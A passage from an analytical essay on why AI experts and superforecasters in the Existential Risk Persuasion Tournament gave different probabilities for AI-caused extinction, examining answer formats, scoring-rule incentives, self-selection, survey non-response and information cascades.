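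The XPT experts' median doesn't depend on those highest estimates, though. If the experts' answers were spread as evenly as they appear to be, about eight of the 29 lay between the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the experts' median of 3%, counting the person at the median. The percentage format could explain the whole gap if just those eight experts would have given less than 0.38% in another format and the superforecasters' answers would have stayed the same. This seems unlikely, because the format would have had to mislead eight experts badly and the superforecasters hardly at all, but the sample is too small to rule it out.

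FRI tested the 1-in-X format only on the public, and there seems to be no published experiment in which both experts and superforecasters answered the extinction question in both formats. The evidence for this explanation therefore comes from people in neither group. FRI has since announced plans to find better ways to elicit forecasts of low-probability events.

Such an experiment would not be difficult. Researchers could ask both groups about AI extinction, using the XPT's definition, once as a percentage and once as 1 in X. They would need to vary the examples separately, showing some people rare events such as deaths from lightning, others common ones such as the roll of a die, and the rest none. Otherwise the result would be ambiguous in the same way as FRI's follow-up. LEAP's panel already includes both groups, but it has only about 60 superforecasters, and splitting people whose answers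 differ so widely into small groups would give noisy results. It would be better for each person to answer in both formats, several months apart and in random order.

The researchers would then compare the ratio between the two groups' medians across formats. If the ratio stayed near eight, the format would not explain the gap, even if every estimate fell a thousandfold. If it shrank to two in the 1-in-X version, most of the XPT's gap would depend on its use of percentages. The same design could test the effect of definitions by giving half of each group the AI Impacts wording about disempowerment and the other half the XPT's wording about 5,000 survivors.

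The researchers could also ask participants whether AI extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than each of several familiar events, before having them turn their answers into a probability. The experts' median of 3% is roughly the chance of rolling a double six, and the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is a little more than the chance that a stranger's birthday is tomorrow. An expert who accepted 3% but thought extinction was less likely than a double six would learn that the percentage was not a good measure of their belief.

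## Incentives when a forecast can never be scored

Participants who know exactly what 3% means may still have little reason to work out whether it is right, or to report their real estimate. Tournaments usually give them a reason by scoring their answers against what happens. But nobody can score a forecast about extinction by 2100 in time to reward the person who made it, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score it. Participants might therefore report numbers somewhat different from what they believe, or feel free to believe whatever suits them.

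### How the Brier score rewards honesty

Many forecasting tournaments use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance gets a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 if it rains and 0.3² = 0.09 if it stays dry.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters expect the smallest penalty when they report what they really believe. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30%, and says so, expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she says 10% instead, her expected penalty rises to 0.25, and it rises by the same amount if she says 50%. In general, someone who believes q and reports p expects a penalty of

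q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is the same as q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster's report can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when the report equals the belief.

### Why the rule fails for extinction

In the first version of the formula, q(1 − p)² is the expected penalty for giving too low a probability to an event that then happens. If the event is human extinction, no one is left to impose or suffer the penalty. That leaves only (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p is zero. To minimize the expected penalty, a forecaster should therefore report zero whether they believe the risk is 3% or 60%.

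The incentive to understate a forecast is small when the probability is small. Someone who believes the risk is 3% and reports it receives a penalty of 0.03² = 0.0009 if humanity survives. If a tournament paid $100 for a perfect score and deducted the penalty in proportion, honesty would cost this person nine cents. It would cost someone at the superforecasters' median of 0.38% about a seventh of a cent, someone at 20% $4, and someone at 60% $36.

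(The loss is this small partly because the Brier score squares it. Under the logarithmic rule, another proper rule, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An honest 3% then costs about 4% as much as a fifty-fifty forecast, compared with 0.4% under the Brier score. The best report is still zero.)

This kind of gaming would tend to hide a gap between the groups. The money a forecaster can expect to gain by reporting zero rises with the square of their true forecast, so an expert at 3% has about 62 times as much to gain as a superforecaster at 0.38%. If both groups responded to money in the same way, the experts would have lowered their answers more, and the true gap would be larger than the published one. For gaming to produce the eightfold gap, superforecasters would have to be far more willing than experts to misreport for a few cents.

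### What survival to 2100 would show

Suppose someone checked the forecasts in 2100 and found humanity alive. The experts' median implies a 97% chance of that outcome, and the superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% chance. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the outcome favours one forecast over the other, is 0.97/0.9962, about 0.974. An observer who had thought the two figures equally likely to be right would lower the probability of the experts' figure being right from 50% to 49.3%.

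The odds would reach ten to one in the superforecasters' favour only after about 86 independent risks, each with the same pair of forecasts, had failed to come true. A weather forecaster can collect that many results in three months, whereas the question of AI extinction by 2100 has only one.

Human survival would count heavily only against the forecasts of the most alarmed participants. Someone who put extinction at 90% gave survival a 10% chance, about a tenth of the probability the superforecasters gave it.

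### What the XPT paid for

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI used a proper scoring rule for its short-run bonuses. On each long-run question, it asked participants for their own belief and for two predictions, one of the superforecasters' answers and one of the experts', and it rewarded only the predictions. Hadshar describes the XPT's forecasts as "incentivized" and lists this among their advantages over earlier expert surveys, but the description doesn't fit the headline figures, which are participants' own beliefs. Karger called those unincentivised, as in an ordinary survey.

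As a result, no participant lost even nine cents by answering 3% instead of zero. Participants also gained nothing directly from working carefully on their own forecasts, although thinking hard about the question may have helped them predict other people's.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for exactly this kind of question a few months before the XPT began. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

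1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them at random into teams that can't communicate with one another.
2. Each forecaster answers the question, knowing that the organisers will compare the answer with the other team's median.
3. The organisers calculate that median and square its distance from each forecaster's answer.
4. They pay the largest prizes for the smallest squared distances, which they can do within days.

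The method relies on each team expecting the other to forecast well. If the other team is trying to find the truth and is likely to succeed, a forecaster's best prediction of its answer is her own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

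Forecasters could also settle on an answer that takes little effort. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if all three answers match. They would say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three give it, so the prize doesn't guarantee that anyone will do the modelling. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, they can win only by doing it too.

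The argument also assumes that everyone who does the work will arrive at the same answer. That may be reasonable for a question with good data. But people who worked on AI extinction for months still disagreed widely, so Bob could model the problem as carefully as Anna and still fail to match her answer. His best strategy would then be to study Anna instead of the problem.

### Whether it tracks accuracy

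Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the five best Brier scores and a second group the same prizes for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. They told a third group that the winners would be picked at random.

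The median forecaster in the Brier group was 0.19 standard deviations more accurate than the median forecaster in the group with random prizes. For the reciprocal group the advantage was 0.18, and the difference between the two rewarded groups could easily be chance. When the researchers scored people's full range of estimates instead of only their central one, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the Brier group but still beat the unrewarded one. (Prizes for only the top five give people some reason to gamble on an unusual answer, so neither reward was a pure test of its rule.)

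The experiment also suggests that the XPT may have lost roughly a fifth of a standard deviation in accuracy by not rewarding people's own beliefs, a noticeable but modest amount. The 17 superforecasters who took the same survey, also with prizes for accuracy, were a further 0.34 standard deviations ahead of the Brier group. However, all ten questions resolved within four weeks, and none was about anything as improbable or unfamiliar as extinction.

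In a second study, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies or bundles of policies would affect American Covid deaths. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Karger and colleagues take this as a sign that the method gives stable results, but two teams can also agree closely because they share the same mistaken assumptions. The forecasters underestimated deaths in both years. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September.

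These studies tested whether rewarding people for matching good forecasters makes their forecasts accurate. A related claim is that people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting events. Hadshar reports some evidence for this on short-run questions but says it is unclear whether it holds for long-run ones. Outside FRI, Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) include such "intersubjective" measures among five ways to spot skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* adds that scores based on real outcomes are also imperfect because they partly reflect luck.

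### How it can reward conformity

A forecaster who knows something that the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone who has read a relevant article in a language few people know. Their remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. This works for an isolated fact, but less well for knowledge that takes years of training to acquire, because everyone on a team may lack it.

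The same problem arises when a forecaster thinks the other team is biased. In the researchers' model, people care about both being right and matching the others, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the others. Someone who gives the two equal weight, believes the risk is 3% and expects the others to say 0.4% will report 1.7%. A larger reward for matching moves the report closer to 0.4%. The researchers avoid this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is unbiased, so that people expect the others' estimates to match their own on average.

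Some forecasters do adjust the beliefs they report. After the Covid study, the researchers asked participants anonymously whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who answered, 12 said they always had and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by about 15% on average. An effect of that size would be small compared with an eightfold gap, and FRI further reduced the risk of misreporting in the XPT by asking participants separately for their own beliefs and their predictions of others' forecasts. An expert could give 3% as her own belief, predict 0.4% for the superforecasters, and be rewarded for the prediction without changing the belief she reported.

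### The XPT's best reciprocal scorers

In both groups, the participants who best predicted others' answers tended to give lower risk estimates. The table shows the medians Hadshar reports for the top fifth of each group (five AI experts and 16 superforecasters). The last two columns compare the experts' median with the superforecasters', first for the top fifths and then for the full groups.

| Outcome | By | Top-fifth experts | Top-fifth superforecasters | Ratio in top fifths | Ratio in full groups |
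|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.0003% | 0.0001% | 3 | 200 |
| Extinction | 2050 | 0.08% | 0.002% | 40 | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 0.24% | 0.088% | 2.7 | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 30 | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 0.5% | 0.46% | 1.1 | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 3% | 1.82% | 1.6 | 6 |

The best-scoring experts gave extinction by 2100 a lower probability than the median for all superforecasters, and the gap in log-odds was about half its usual size. One reading is that better forecasters see less risk, and that experts and superforecasters agree more closely when both are good at forecasting.

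This reading calls for caution because the median of five experts is one person's answer and the pattern isn't consistent. The ratio for extinction by 2050 was slightly larger among the top scorers than in the full groups. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no link between short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates, which would be surprising if low estimates were a sign of general forecasting skill.

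Hadshar cautions that the superforecasters may have scored higher because they knew their friends' opinions. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers, but the superforecasters were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

A low estimate can also produce a good score without any skill. Two participants might both assume that everyone agrees with them, one believing 0.2% and the other 30%. The actual medians are 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts, so the first participant would miss by about 0.2 and 2.8 percentage points, and the second by at least 27 points on both. If the XPT used squared distances, as the 2021 study did, the first would score far better even though both made the same mistake. Strong proponents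 of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts.

### When feedback is decades away

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues offered the explanation that participants were looking to confirm what they already thought. This could happen without anyone misreporting a belief, as long as people are "boundedly rational", meaning they have limited time and attention and take short cuts.

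People look less for evidence that confirms their views when they know they will soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster predicting next month's election has good reason to look for polls that contradict her, because missing them could lead to a bad score and some embarrassment. If she is forecasting for 2100, she can collect arguments for her own view without facing those consequences. Her inclinations can therefore influence her estimate more when feedback is further away.

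This would explain why the strongest proponents of AI risk were especially extreme on long-range questions but not on short-range ones. Similarly, according to a passage from FRI's original report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, experts and superforecasters differed little or not at all on three questions about how well AI would do on standard tests by 2030.

But people who weighed the evidence fairly could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it can outdo people at almost everything will expect little harm in the next few years and perhaps a great deal by 2100. Her short-range forecasts will be ordinary because her theory predicts nothing unusual yet. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need short-range questions on which her theory does predict something unusual.

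The gap in percentage points widens with the horizon, which fits the receding-feedback explanation, but the ratio is largest for 2030, which doesn't. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because feedback can't keep such tiny probabilities accurate. If humanity reaches 2031, neither an expert who said 0.02% nor a superforecaster who said 0.0001% will appear to have been wrong.

Superforecasters could also search for confirmation. In log-odds, the lowest tenth of their answers on AI extinction by 2100 are further from their median than an answer of 99% is from the experts' median. Extreme answers near zero attract less notice because they resemble the ordinary assumption that nothing will happen.

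### Reputation

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock expected participants in such tournaments to be motivated by reputation and a sincere wish to reduce the risks, as well as by money.

A high forecast of extinction risk looks worse with every year that passes without extinction, while a low one looks sensible for as long as anyone is alive to judge it. Concern for their track records should therefore lower superforecasters' estimates, if it affects them at all.

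Incentives could push experts' forecasts up or down. A researcher whose funding and standing depend on AI risk being important would find it awkward to call the risk one in a million, but the same researcher might lose respect in a sceptical university department by calling it 30%.

These rewards depend on whether colleagues find an estimate reasonable now, not on what happens in 2100. Reputation therefore works rather like reciprocal scoring with a person's own colleagues as the other team, and it could pull experts towards one figure and superforecasters towards another. But by the end of the XPT, participants had seen their teammates' forecasts and their answers still varied enormously, so any effort to match their colleagues had largely failed.

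### Scott Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concluded that bad incentives could not explain away the XPT's results. He points out that most of the money went to persuasive arguments, forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, and predictions of other people's answers. For the rest, FRI was mostly asking people with good records for their honest opinion, and he thinks such people can be smart and honest without being paid. He also argues that a difference between 0.4% and 3% isn't worth gaming, because everyone involved understood that survival would be weak evidence for either number.

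His argument works well against deliberate misreporting. The calculation for survival to 2100 supports him, and participants had no money at stake on their own beliefs. The argument works less well for people with very high estimates, who would be embarrassed if humanity survived, but the medians don't depend on how high those estimates are.

Alexander shows that participants had almost no reason to lie, but this doesn't refute the receding-feedback explanation. Karger and colleagues are concerned that participants also had little reason to look for their own mistakes. An honest person can search selectively for evidence without noticing, and is freer to do so because humanity's survival would prove so little about the forecast.

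### How much of the gap a missing score can explain

Comparing forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction gives a rough limit on how much it matters that nobody would be left to score an extinction forecast. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people who could compare forecasts with events. If superforecasters gave low extinction estimates because no one would be around to correct them, their catastrophe estimates should have been much closer to the experts'. But the gap in log-odds was 1.8 for catastrophe by 2100, compared with 2.1 for extinction. Even if the absence of survivors explained the entire difference between these two gaps, it would account for only about an eighth of the extinction gap.

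Carelessness is also a poor explanation for the gap. FRI did not reward either group for its own beliefs, and the 2021 experiment suggests that forecasts are somewhat less accurate without such rewards. But this would create a gap only if it made experts' forecasts too high or superforecasters' forecasts too low, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it does.

A selective search for evidence could explain more, particularly why the gap lasted, because months of discussion do little to change the minds of people who use them to collect arguments for their own side. But the gap was wider before the two groups had argued, so selective searching during the tournament can't have created it.

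By 2022, some AI experts had been thinking about extinction for a long time without any event that could have shown them to be wrong. Over those years, searching for confirmation might have turned a slight initial worry into a high estimate. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. It also doesn't explain why the experts leaned towards worry and the superforecasters away from it, because it only strengthens whatever people already lean towards.

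## Self-selection of worried people into AI-risk expertise

People may become experts on AI risk because they already worry about it. This would explain why the AI experts leaned towards worry in the first place, which a selective search for evidence can't, because it only strengthens a leaning that people already have. A student who thinks AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to spend a career on the problem, while a classmate who finds the idea silly will probably work on something else. Ten years later, only the worried student is an expert on AI risk. Experts surveyed would then report a lot of worry even if none of them had learned anything that would alarm the classmate.

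Even among people who already work in AI, beliefs can affect who takes part in a study. Organisers decide whom to recruit and may look where worried people gather. The people they contact then decide whether to take part, and those who think the subject is important are more likely to do so. Entry into the field, recruitment and response can each bias the sample separately, so correcting one doesn't correct the others. For example, drawing names at random from a list of AI researchers removes the organisers' influence over whom to invite but doesn't affect who replies.

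### How strong the selection would have to be

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs. In it, each person in a pool of potential experts has a credence in AI extinction, meaning the probability they give it. The base-10 logarithm of these credences follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of the pool are within a factor of ten of the median. Each tenfold rise in credence triples a person's chance of becoming an expert, so someone at 10% is three times as likely to become one as someone at 1%, and nine times as likely as someone at 0.1%.

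Let x be the logarithm of a person's credence, μ its mean in the pool, σ its standard deviation and m the multiplier (here 3). The share of the pool at x is proportional to exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²), and the chance of becoming an expert is proportional to mˣ. Multiplying the two gives the distribution among experts, which is another bell curve with the same spread, centred on

μ + σ² ln m

With σ = 1 and m = 3, the centre moves up by ln 3, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude, so the experts' median is about 12 times the pool's. A factor of 8, as in the XPT, needs a shift of only 0.9 orders of magnitude, or m of about 2.5. The multipliers of successive filters multiply together, so entry, recruitment and response could jointly produce the whole gap if each had a multiplier of 1.35.

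The answer depends heavily on how scattered beliefs are in the pool:

| Standard deviation of beliefs (orders of magnitude) | Multiplier needed for an eightfold gap |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.25 |

At least a tenth of the superforecasters gave answers more than four orders of magnitude below their median, which suggests a wide spread. This spread would make even a faint preference sufficient if the multiplier were the same at every credence, as the model assumes. But someone who puts the risk at one in a billion is hardly less likely to take up AI safety than someone who puts it at one in a hundred million, because neither will consider it. Differences between tiny credences therefore widen the spread but add little to the selection.

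The model also treats the superforecasters as typical of the pool and assumes that nobody leaves the field or changes their mind after entering it. Because it uses credences instead of odds, some credences can exceed 100%. With a pool median of 0.38% and a multiplier of 2.5, this would happen for about 7% of the experts. Using log-odds fixes this and barely changes the median. People choose careers for many reasons besides worry, such as salary or a liking for mathematics, but the model can account for those with a smaller multiplier.

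### Where the XPT found its experts

The tournament's organisers had good reason to look for experts among people who study existential risk. According to FRI's original report, they contacted organisations working on it, university departments and research labs, and advertised through blogs and Twitter. They also posted a call on the Effective Altruism Forum for people who had studied existential-risk topics, "formally or informally", and could spend at least three hours a week forecasting for three or four months. They offered participants between $2,000 and $10,000. In the post, the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, endorsed the tournament as a high-impact way to spend time. His endorsement would appeal mainly to people who already think that extinction risk matters.

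The resulting group of experts had much closer ties to effective altruism than the superforecasters did. In the report, about 42% of the experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The report also found that 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

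These percentages cover all 80 experts, 32 of whom FRI classified as AI experts. The rest were 15 generalists who study long-run risks, 12 specialists in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, and nine in climate. The share of meetup-goers among the AI experts could be quite different from 42%.

If the share was the same among the 29 AI experts who forecast extinction, about 12 of them had been to an effective altruism meetup. In the most extreme case, those 12 gave the highest estimates. If the experts' answers were spread as evenly as they appear to be, the median of the other 17 would then be about 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%. If the 12 were scattered evenly through the group, leaving them out would hardly change the median. The ties to effective altruism could therefore account for nearly all of the gap or none of it. Comparing the forecasts of AI experts who had and hadn't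 attended a meetup would narrow this down, but it wouldn't show whether people went because they were already worried or became worried through the people they met there.

In his interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger called FRI's recruitment "somewhat ad hoc" and said the experts may have been younger than people usually picture experts. He would have preferred to start with, say, 2,000 people chosen by a clear rule and sample from them. Readers could then see which larger group the answers were supposed to represent.

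The 2023 adversarial collaboration shows how much a group's median forecast can depend on who is recruited. FRI selected the concerned participants because they were worried about AI, partly in response to critics who had objected that the XPT's experts weren't the best advocates for that view. The concerned group's initial median was about eight times that of the XPT experts, though the outcome was defined slightly more broadly. So two groups of domain experts can differ as much as the XPT's experts and superforecasters did.

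### Who agreed to take part

Selection into the tournament may have made the XPT's gap smaller. Karger suggested the most worried experts might have declined to take part because they would rather spend 50 hours reducing a risk than forecasting it. Three superforecasters told him they were staying out because they thought the experts were wrong, and that they would rather do crosswords or read. If many others stayed out for these reasons, the experts who took part were less worried than those who didn't, and the superforecasters who took part were more worried.

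Three people alone can't have made much difference, since adding three answers of zero to the 88 superforecasters' forecasts would move the median down by only a place or two. Karger was also not very concerned about the missing experts, because the XPT's expert figures were similar to those in earlier surveys. This is only partly reassuring, since those surveys also relied on whoever agreed to answer.

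One reader of the XPT results suggested that the experts who signed up may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end humanity this century. Spending months on a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but strange for a scientist with a full-time job. The reader took the experts' much higher dropout rate as a sign that many had second thoughts about joining, though they could equally have been busy. Researchers could test the theory by giving participants a personality test, or by running the same tournament with academics from unrelated fields whose time is just as scarce. If those academics also gave high estimates, willingness to join would explain the experts' high estimates better than knowledge of AI does.

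Dropout is another kind of selection. It can't have created the gap, which was already there in the first forecasts, but it may have narrowed it. Karger said that the participants who stayed hardly changed their minds, yet the experts' median fell from 6% to 3%. Part of that fall could be due to worried experts leaving.

### Non-response in surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts avoids bias from where it recruits by starting with a list of researchers unrelated to AI risk. For its 2022 survey, it took everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, split them at random between its own survey and another team's, and emailed those whose addresses it could find. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17%. In 2023 it used six publication venues, and 15% of the people it contacted took part.

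Grace and colleagues argue that a 15% response rate is normal for this kind of survey. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26% and tended to have lower rates when the mailing was larger, and a survey of life scientists with a rate of 15.7%. But a sample can be biased even if its response rate is normal, and skeptical readers suspect that the median risk estimate would be much lower if everyone replied.

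In 2023, according to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts looked up demographic details of a large number of non-respondents to see how well its sample represented the whole list. This check can show whether too many respondents came from one region, for example, but not whether too many were worried about AI risk, because people's public profiles don't include their opinion of it.

Still, we can work out how different the researchers who didn't reply would have to be for the median of everyone on the list to be as low as the superforecasters' 0.38%. In the December 2024 survey that Hanania reports, a quarter of the respondents put the risk at 1% or less, so no more than about a quarter can have put it at 0.38% or less. If the same was true in 2023, at least 54% of those who didn't reply would have to be at or below 0.38%, more than twice the share among those who did.

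The selection model makes this look even less likely. With beliefs spread over one order of magnitude, raising a true median of 0.38% to the 5% that AI Impacts found would take a multiplier of about 3. Given an overall response rate of 15%, a researcher at 0.38% would have had about an 8% chance of replying, and one at 38% about a 75% chance. Few surveys get three quarters of any group to reply. This one also covered at length when AI would be able to do things like fold laundry or write a hit song, so a researcher didn't have to care about extinction to find it interesting. Non-response could still have had a smaller effect, such as doubling the median, which would take a multiplier of only about 1.35.

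AI Impacts asked two extinction questions in both 2022 and 2023, and the median answer to each stayed the same, even though the 2023 survey had about four times as many respondents and drew on more venues. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a bias present in both surveys would not show up in this comparison.

### Risk specialists and other AI researchers

The AI Impacts respondents, who qualified by publishing papers, were not much less worried than the XPT's experts. Their median was 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years, compared with the XPT experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. If the XPT's experts were worried mainly because worried people go into AI-risk work, researchers who went into AI for reasons other than worry about its risks should be much less worried.

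The researchers' 5% covers disempowerment as well as extinction, which weakens this comparison. If extinction made up only a fifth of the 5%, their figure for extinction would be 1%. The XPT's experts would then have given a probability three times as high as researchers in general, and selection could explain about half of the gap in log-odds between experts and superforecasters. The result is similar when both groups of experts are asked about the same outcome. LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 and the XPT's experts gave 12%, a difference about half the size of the XPT's gap on that question, again in log-odds.

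LEAP is an imperfect control group, however. Murphy and colleagues write that FRI chose its experts for their prominence, looking for people policymakers would be likely to consult. LEAP's policy specialists include staff of GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, organisations that some people presumably join because AI worries them. LEAP's experts also gave their 5% estimate in mid-2026, more than three years after the XPT ended, so any change in opinion since then would also appear as a difference between the panels.

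Neither comparison can detect selection into AI research as a whole, because everyone on either panel who works on AI has already chosen the field. People who expect AI to change the world have more reason to study it than people who expect it to disappoint again, and they are also more likely to think it could be dangerous.

One way around this problem is to look at people with no particular connection to AI. In FRI's survey of the public, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. On the log-odds scale, these graduates were about four fifths of the way from the superforecasters to the AI experts. This suggests that the superforecasters are the unusual group. The evidence is fragile because the public's estimates depended heavily on the answer format. But in the format the XPT used, the experts were not much more worried than people who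 had never chosen to study AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that self-selection explains most of the gap.

### Selection among superforecasters

Superforecasters are also a selected group. Murphy and colleagues use the term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment's questions.

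Nobody asks candidate superforecasters about AI, but the selection process could still favour people who expect little to change. The Forecasting Research Institute found that simple algorithms did well on the XPT's short-run questions, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. If earlier tournaments had a similar mix, forecasters who were quick to expect upheaval would have lost points. Suppose a tournament asks about 100 dramatic events and five of them happen. A forecaster who gives each event a 5% chance gets an average Brier penalty of 0.0475, while one who gives each a 15% chance gets 0.0575. Over many questions, a difference like that helps to decide who finishes in the top 2%.

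The first forecaster deserves to win because 5% was the right answer. Selecting people for this kind of judgment is a problem only if AI differs from the subjects they were tested on.

If the filter did favour people who see little long-run risk, the most accurate XPT participants should have given lower risk estimates. They didn't, since accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with long-run risk estimates. This counts against the theory, but not decisively. About half of the participants had already passed the superforecaster filter, and comparing people who have all passed a test is a poor way to find out what the test selects for. (The filter may not have been very strict, either. One participant later wrote that, as they understood it, FRI had counted them as a superforecaster although they weren't one.)

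Worried forecasters may also leave the superforecaster group. Another reader of the XPT results pointed out that a good forecaster who came to think AI would probably kill everyone might switch to AI safety research. Some evidently stay, since 11% of the superforecasters, or about ten people, had spent more than 200 hours on existential risk in the previous year.

If selection shaped both groups, neither filter would have to be very strong. If the pool's median were about 1%, roughly midway between the two groups on a logarithmic scale, a multiplier of 1.6 would be enough to raise the experts' median to 3%. An equally strong filter in the opposite direction would lower the superforecasters' median to 0.38%.

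### Worry before study or study before worry

People who think the risk is negligible select themselves out of the field, so outsiders are no more a neutral sample than experts are. Their low estimates include many first impressions that they never had a reason to check. A researcher who spends two years studying AI risk and concludes that it is negligible will also probably move on to another subject, so a later survey of AI-risk experts will miss one of the best-informed skeptics.

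Studying AI risk may also make people more concerned about it. An oncologist worries more about a mole than a patient does, presumably because of medical training rather than an anxious temperament. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a link between familiarity and concern, but it can't show which came first because it measured people's beliefs only after they had chosen what to study.

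Separating the effects of selection and study would require a record of what people believed before they entered the field. Researchers could ask several thousand first-year computer science students for their probability of AI extinction and ask them again every few years. If selection explains the whole gap, the students who later go into AI-risk work will already give probabilities about eight times as high as their classmates' in the first year, and the ratio will stay the same. If study explains it all, their estimates will match their classmates' at first and rise after they start studying AI risk. Such a rise could also come from the influence of new colleagues rather than the arguments, so the researchers would also need to follow students who read the same material without joining the field.

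Researchers could answer parts of the question sooner with existing data. In 2022, AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, to compare the same people's answers over time. Recording who had since moved into safety research would show whether those people were already more worried in 2016. FRI may be able to check its own recruitment, because the form for people interested in the XPT included questions about their views on existential risk. Comparing the applicants it accepted with those it turned down, and those who finished with those who dropped out, would measure two of the filters directly. It wouldn't measure entry into the field, since most applicants had presumably studied the subject before they applied.

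To test for non-response bias, AI Impacts could offer a much larger payment to a random subset of the researchers it surveys. If more of them replied and their median estimate of extinction risk was lower, the researchers who usually reply must be more worried than those who don't.

The most direct test of whether studying AI risk makes people more worried would be to choose at random which researchers get paid to study it for several months. All the researchers, chosen or not, would estimate the risk of extinction before and after. Because the choice was random, a larger rise among those who studied AI risk couldn't be due to worried people choosing to study it.

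## Shared beliefs within expert and forecaster communities

Someone who takes a job in AI safety reads new arguments and gains new colleagues. If her estimate of extinction risk rises from 1% to 5% over two years, the arguments may have persuaded her, or she may have drifted towards her colleagues' views. Superforecasters could drift towards their peers' low estimates in the same way.

Some participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration suspected that the other side's community had shaped its beliefs. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Blake, complained that the concerned group spent too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity". They also quote Peter McCluskey, an XPT participant, who said he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI is constantly discussed, that he had mostly forgotten that some smart people thought recent progress was hype. He said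 he wasn't ready to explain why he disagreed when he met some of them in the tournament.

### How an information cascade starts

In an information cascade, people reasonably ignore their own information because other people's choices seem to be better evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this with people who decide in turn whether to adopt something, which here could be the view that extinction from AI is a serious risk. At the start, adopting is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person gets a private signal that is correct with probability p, which is more than half. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not their signals.

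Suppose p is 60%. A cascade can then start as follows:

1. The first person has only her own signal and follows it. Say it is favourable, so she adopts.
2. The second person can infer the first signal. If his own is also favourable, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Say he adopts.
3. The third person adopts whatever her signal is. Even an unfavourable one only cancels the first person's, and the second person's choice still counts slightly in favour, although he may have tossed a coin. The odds are 8 to 7 that adopting is right.
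4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have adopted anyway. He is in the same position as she was, so he adopts too, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as if they were first. But the chance that ten people will decide without starting a cascade is less than one in a thousand.

With signals this weak, 37% of cascades end in the wrong choice, which is hardly better than the 40% error rate of one person deciding alone. If 29 people voted on their own signals without seeing one another's choices, the majority would be wrong only about 14% of the time. An outsider who saw 29 people adopt in a row and assumed they had chosen independently would put the odds that they were right at more than 120,000 to 1, when the odds in a cascade are only 12 to 7.

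### Whether AI risk looks like a cascade

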